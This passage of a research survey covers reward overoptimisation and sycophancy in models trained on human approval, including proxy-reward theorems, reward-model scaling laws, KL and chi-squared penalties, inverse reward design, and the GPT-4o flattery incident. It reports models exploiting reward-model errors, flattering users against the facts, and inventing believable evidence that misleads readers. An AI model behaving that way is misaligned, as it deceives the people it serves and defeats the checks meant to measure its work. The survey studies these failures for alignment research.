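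Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy contains only the first two, which are easier to measure. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with a chronological ranking that is good for diversity and well-being.

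| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy first corrects an imbalance and then creates the opposite one. The final loss is modest here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name, whatever algorithm the robot uses:

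1. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it takes, than the one before. It fails if someone values two attributes at a fixed rate relative to each other and can always exchange them at that rate. Giving up all of one for the other then leaves her no worse off, so a proxy that includes only one of them does no harm.

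The theorem covers only what happens in the limit, not how soon the damage begins. Reviewers also questioned how far the results apply to current real-world systems, according to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid side effects on things nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person could keep revising the proxy. At the start of the example, a little attention given to revenue adds seven times as much utility as the same amount given to diversity, so revenue belongs in the proxy. Once all four attributes reach 5, revenue no longer has this advantage, and the person should stop the system or change its goal. Revising the proxy works only if the robot moves slowly enough for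 her to react, leaves her free to intervene, and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something for the proxy. If the robot might waste resources, the only policy with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a reward function would have to contain to be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy reward exactly. They call a result catastrophic if its true reward falls below a chosen threshold, which lies between the true reward of an untrained policy and that of single-mindedly pursuing an arbitrary goal. The danger in this model comes from competence, since an untrained robot, for example, falls over and does no harm.

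They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

D / p bits of information about the true reward

where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If rewards run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, then D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer has to supply 2.3 million bits. An answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, so that means at least 2.3 million comparisons, and with p at one in a billion it means 2.3 billion.

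These large numbers depend on assuming that rewards for different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. Real preferences are related, since someone who dislikes one patch of lava dislikes the next one too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number would stay enormous because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. They still treat the groups as independent of each other, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

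They also prove a more hopeful result. If some of the best untrained policies turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation together beat doing nothing useful. The proof does not give developers a way to find the right degree.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for people

Finding where the true reward starts to fall requires many measurements, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then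 optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. Here that is the average, over the responses the optimised policy writes, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimised policy writes responses that the starting policy would seldom have written. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n. They let d stand for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

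gold score = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit runs out. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example:

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | **1.00** |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
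| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. The curve held, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

This curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further for the same benefit, so a KL divergence that is dangerous for one method may be harmless for the other.

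Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

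Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. Longer answers might be better throughout the training data, for instance, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even after it stops helping. They draw this conclusion because random error in the scores does not explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score always selects for a higher gold score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, 80% of any gain in the proxy is real.

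Collecting new comparisons during training should also help, according to their formula. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model for each, the predicted score rises by βd log k. With β = 0.25 and four stages, the gain is about 0.35d. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

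Using a gold model in place of human judges lets researchers measure the true reward precisely and as often as necessary, and vary one factor at a time. This shows how errors in copying a judge grow under optimisation, but it cannot reveal the judge's own errors. When people prefer a response that only looks good, or one that flatters them, the gold model learns their mistake and the experiment treats it as correct. The gold model and the proxies were also all built from GPT-3 models, so the gold model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than people are. Gao and colleagues give this similarity as one reason their results might not transfer.

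### Later measurements

The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment algorithms, which skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. These algorithms overoptimise even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and found that the formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve fitted to the KL divergence. Correcting for the length of responses did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

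Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer and larger models to look for one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

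In a simple theory, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can then gain at most σ√(2K) on average. This limit is proportional to d = √K, which matches the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the best possible result is to pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M), which grows slowly with M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

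The experiments also showed this slow growth. With the smallest proxies and error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two logarithmic fits. With larger proxies and error-free labels, the square root fit clearly better. Both fits support the main conclusion that each further improvement takes many times more data.

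A developer who accepts this result should let K grow in proportion to log M. Less optimisation leaves information in the data unused, and more risks going past the peak. But the theory itself does not predict a decline, because its ideal learner treats every response it has no information about as average, so further optimisation neither helps nor harms. Real reward models give unfamiliar responses widely varying scores, which makes the models exploitable. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold score, which a developer with real users cannot see, and they have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They don't refit the formula d(α − βd), so their work adds to the older curves more than it replaces them.

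Problems with checkable answers need no stand-in, because a program can decide whether a response is right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, all scored by reward models. The chance that at least one of n responses is correct can only rise with n, but the reward model picks a correct one only if it scores higher than every wrong one. The same applies to the example with the unusual style, where at n = 100 the language model has almost certainly written a good response, but the developer keeps one only 37% of the time.

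The paper sorts the resulting curves into four types according to the tails of the two sets of scores. For the type in which accuracy rises and then falls, the theory's prediction of the best n agreed with the data. This is a more direct test than a gold model can provide, because it uses the true reward rather than a model's estimate of it. However, the test covers only tasks with right or wrong answers, where developers have the least need for a reward model.

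### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

The penalty that RLHF uses to keep a model near its starting point is usually a multiple of the KL divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did little more than stop the optimisation early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the settings of their training algorithm.

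Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a reward model makes rare but enormous errors, a policy can exploit them while incurring only a small KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy writes a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000. A policy that writes this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the starting policy, but its average score rises by about 10. Its users gain nothing, because the only change is that they see the worthless response more often.

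Whether such policies exist depends on how fast the largest errors grow as responses become rarer. Raising the probability of a very rare response from p to a small fixed level increases the KL divergence roughly in proportion to log(1/p).

| Original probability of the response | log(1/p) | Error if errors are normal | Error if they have a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 14 | 4.8 | 1,000 |
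| 1 in a trillion | 28 | 7.0 | 1,000,000 |

In the last column, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². With normal errors, KL divergence grows faster than the score as a policy favours rarer responses. With heavy-tailed errors, the score grows faster, so some policy achieves an arbitrarily high score at a tiny KL divergence, with no more true reward than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so the theorem shows what could happen but doesn't show that those models have this problem. Even light tails don't give complete protection, because the result for light-tailed errors assumes that they are independent of the true reward, and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that real errors are not.

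A different penalty reacts more strongly to rare behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. They measure change by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average squared relative change in how often the policy takes each action in each state. The average runs over the starting policy's behaviour, and rewards are in units of their standard deviation there. Then

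true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The square root is the most the policy could have gained from the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. At r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 if χ² is 1, and at least 0.14 if χ² is 4. If χ² is 9, the lower limit is negative, so a true gain is not guaranteed. The policy that writes the worthless response 1% of the time has a χ² of about 100, so a penalty based on χ² would stop it.

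It also matters that the penalty applies to the states the policy visits as well as the actions it takes. If a driver jerks the wheel once and lands in a ditch, only one action out of thousands has changed, but the car is in a different place for the rest of the journey. A penalty on actions alone would be very small, even though the visited states have changed a lot. This distinction disappears for a language model whose whole response counts as one action, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters.

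The guarantee requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward, which a developer can only estimate, and it does not cover behaviour that the starting policy never shows. Any penalty of this kind also holds back real improvements. If the starting policy writes the best response to a question only once in a million times, the penalty treats that response the same as an equally rare worthless one.

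### Several reward models and a pessimistic score

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree, for instance by using the lowest score. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of overrating a response, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000.

But reward models trained on the same data do not make independent errors. In the feeding task that Tien and colleagues simulated, five networks trained on the same movements could all give a high reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the cost of training several reward models also makes ensembles impractical for organisations, which typically train only one for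 each domain.

That paper proposes a remedy for best-of-n sampling that works with a single, unmodified reward model. Exploration methods give a learner a bonus for curiosity, and the remedy adapts this idea to make sampling pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. The paper also describes an earlier method that adjusts the sampling procedure and is provably optimal if the reward model has a small average squared error on the starting policy's responses. In the earlier example, the average squared error is only 0.04, yet optimisation without a limit loses everything. A method that is optimal given the average error can therefore still do badly if one of the rare errors is large.

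### Treating the reward function as evidence

All these remedies keep the inferred reward as the goal and limit how hard the machine pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind.

In their example, Alice is programming a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on maps with dirt, grass and targets. She never thought of lava, so the function doesn't include it. A robot that takes the function literally assigns lava no penalty and drives through it.

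The alternative is to ask which true rewards would have led her to write this function. The robot assumes that a designer chooses a reward with a probability proportional to

exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

where β again stands for her reliability. The training maps contained no lava, so every possible value for lava leads to the same behaviour there. Alice's function therefore reveals nothing about lava, and the robot's beliefs on that point stay as the prior set them.

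Suppose the robot can reach the target in four steps, two of them over lava, or in eight steps by going around the lava. Each step lowers the total reward by 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for a square of lava.

| Value of a square of lava | Return of the direct route | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | **−4** | −8 |
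| Worst case | −24 | **−8** |

If a robot is uncertain about its reward but maximises the average, the good and bad possibilities cancel out and it still crosses the lava, just as the literal robot does. It also has to be cautious, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from its beliefs.

They tested this in simulated grids. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than the literal one. In another version, two sensors classified the terrain the same way during training, but in the test maps one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors classified as one.

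In the hardest versions, the robot had no input that identified lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava fairly well when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot has less reason to be cautious when an earlier stage has labelled something unfamiliar as something familiar.

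The method's requirements are hard to meet outside a grid. The robot must know which environments the designer had in mind, and its set of candidate rewards must include a good approximation to the true one. The researchers considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no weighted sum of them that describes what Alice wants. The researchers also simulated Alice, with simple errors, and did not test the method on rewards written by people. Planning for the worst case is also technically difficult because rewards have no natural zero, so the robot's choice depends on what it compares each route with.

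Caution also makes the robot miss good things that the designer forgot to include. If the unfamiliar squares held a pot of gold, the robot's beliefs and the table would be the same, and it would still take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer, because one answer about the new terrain would resolve uncertainty that planning cannot.

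## Observations of language models trained on human approval

Nobody can directly observe the true reward of a chatbot's users, but researchers can often check whether an answer is true. This lets them study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts, where the answer that wins approval is not the accurate one.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The assistants praised an argument more when the user had said they liked it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer and asked if it was sure. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The developers had trained all five on human feedback, but the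 assistants had first learned from large amounts of text, so these results alone don't establish that the feedback caused the behaviour.

### How often raters reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public dataset, HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to predict the human rater's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the strongest effects, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

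Optimisation can amplify a weak preference. With the usual KL penalty, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is its score and τ the weight of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ only in that one agrees with the user. If raters choose that one 56% of the time, its Bradley–Terry score is 0.24 higher. At τ = 0.1, the trained model writes it about 11 times as often as the other, or 92% of the times it writes either. If the agreeable response is also false, raters' preference for truth lowers its score, and the outcome depends on which preference is stronger.

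A language model should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to judge both how far a response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of test items. The researchers applied this method to three public datasets.

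| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

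Some of this preference is deserved, since the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the user had made a valid factual claim. The preference is worrying when the user was wrong, and in those cases the results differ between datasets. For invalid claims about moral questions or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The stakes had no consistent effect either. The gap rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

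The difference between the datasets may come from the raters' situation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages. A visitor who describes a quarrel and votes for the reply that takes his side may want reassurance, or the reply may have convinced him that he was right. His vote is the same in both cases, so a reward model that learns from it to score agreement highly may have learned what he wants, at least at that moment, or it may have learned his mistake.

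If most users in a dataset are right, agreement with them and accuracy usually occur together, so a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, much as the networks of Tien and colleagues learned to reward a robot arm's speed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it, because they audited the ratings without training a model on them.

### Length, hedging and inherited values

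Auditors of reward models have to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Longer answers often contain more useful information, for example, so a reward model may be right to favour them. To separate length from usefulness, auditors change one feature and hold the rest as constant as they can. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this method to vagueness, using a language model to make answers vaguer and then to write a precise version of about the same length.

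In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a public ranking at the time, on school mathematics. Each problem had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding, but none of the five did.

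The oldest design had the familiar bias towards longer answers. It did no better than chance on solutions of normal length but usually ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one when the correct one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

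Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score the confident version of a wrong answer higher than the uncertain version. Training on such scores would push a language model to sound certain whether or not it was right. Raters may have caused this bias by rewarding confidence when they could not check the answer, but the audit tested only the finished reward models, so it cannot show whether they did.

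The researchers reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models with a simple repair. They took the average internal activity of a reward model for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. The model then scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers above direct ones where it ranked them wrongly. So the models apparently contained some information about their own reliability that their scores had not reflected. The same kind of repair did not work well for sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues think is too entangled with other features to lie along one direction.

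Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model keeps some leanings of the language model it started from. Some differences between reward models therefore do not come from raters. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

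In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across 54 questions, the new study found that Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The language models they were built from differed in the same way before any preference training.

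Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In an exploratory test with a third model family, Qwen, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, but their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original model and may have preserved its leanings too.

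The original language model works here much like a prior in Bayesian inference. Few raters have to choose between love and freedom, so the result depends largely on the prior. Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, so at least part of it came from a shortage of data rather than an ambiguity that no data could resolve. Most of the evidence concerns one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues tested only a few of the values on which models might differ.

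### Correct answers against convincing ones

Preference data show which response raters chose, but not whether they could have recognised the better one. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asks for a comment. The researchers compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. They used a reward model to select the persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

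The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a user's misconception above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreeable replies above explained corrections 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to choose explained corrections over agreeable replies, but did so less often as the misconceptions became harder.

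The crowd-workers had no access to the internet, so they probably could not tell which reply was true. A wish to be agreed with is unlikely to explain their mistakes, since they were judging replies to somebody else. They were like the partly informed raters that Lang and colleagues analysed, and asking more people with the same limited information would not fully solve the problem.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses, two forms of sycophancy became less common: adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeating the mistake about the poem both became more common. But the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began,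 so earlier stages of training must have contributed. A reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it. Because this one did not, the results support the claim that the reward failed to correct sycophancy, which is weaker than the claim that the reward caused it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model after adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses. It could therefore distinguish truth from flattery to some extent, but normally gave truth too little weight. In another test, they instructed a language model to be sycophantic and used the reward model, without the added exchange, to choose the best of 4,096 responses. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still sycophantic about 75% of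 the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness before and after training. Their language model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with RLHF against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They hired 35 experienced readers and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

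| | Reward model fitted to judgements of arguments | Reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Readers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that readers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

When Wen and colleagues trained a language model on human approval, people approved more of its answers, but the answers' correctness hardly changed. These people earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so approving a bad answer cost them money. The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. When they trained a model on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less. They also report a rise in approval for computer programs, but the reward there was a hand-written rule (passing the two easiest tests), so that result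 is not evidence about rewards inferred from people.

The result for stories is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received a story cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the language model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

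Chandna and colleagues repeated the training against the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the story again but kept the other changes, the language model did little better than guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They did not repeat the study with human readers or test the other reward model. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help, and that a developer would try to avoid such conditions.

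The original study is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. It is better evidence about an extreme case of partial information, in which neither the judge nor the model has access to the facts. The judge can then reward only persuasion, and the model can learn little else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had noticed a problem by 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

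The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

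Changing the weights of two reward signals can turn training towards flattery even if neither signal gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering reply 2 points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training favours flattery.

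Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and how much people used the model, so it would not reveal the problem if users approved of flattery.

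The case shows that optimising for approval can go wrong in a product, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that removes one change at a time or explains how the company turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a score. Memory may have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. The ratings may also have accurately recorded what users liked in the moment. In planning to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, OpenAI assumes that people's later judgement of a reply reflects what they want better than their first reaction does.

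Research published since then supports the worry that flattery serves people badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite two articles from 2026. The title of the first, by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, gives its conclusion: "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". In the second, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who optimises for a quality users enjoy, such as warmth, can therefore lose accuracy that users need.

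### Approval among other training signals

Human approval is now one of several rewards. OpenAI's 2025 account lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's written description of how its models should behave). OpenAI does not publish how much weight each reward gets, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from learned rewards. The reward model for Claude 2 had already combined people's judgements of helpfulness with an AI system's judgements of harmlessness. Fein and colleagues still describe RLHF as popular in 2026, and note that developers also use reward models to filter data and to choose among finished responses.

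Replacing raters with written principles does not automatically remove the pressure to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained a small language model once with instructions emphasising the value and once with instructions emphasising its opposite.

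After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised the value, 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two was 0.3 points after ten steps, so it grew with optimisation. These rewards came from written instructions, not from human behaviour, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause the problem. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

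The same study measured flattery in 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Their rates of inappropriate agreement on messages written to provoke it ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% when they had no information about the user. On average, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

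A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before his message, raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. A long conversation with personal content raised the rate by about 2 points even when it came from a different person, while a long series of questions about science, mathematics and programming lowered it by 1.45 points.

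Training had finished before any of these tests, so a change in the reward cannot explain why the same model flattered more with a profile than without one. Training on approval may have made the models sensitive to such cues. They may also have learned from ordinary text that writers adapt to their readers, in which case the habit could exist without any reward for it. Separating these explanations would require training otherwise identical models with and without the approval signal, then giving both the same profiles.
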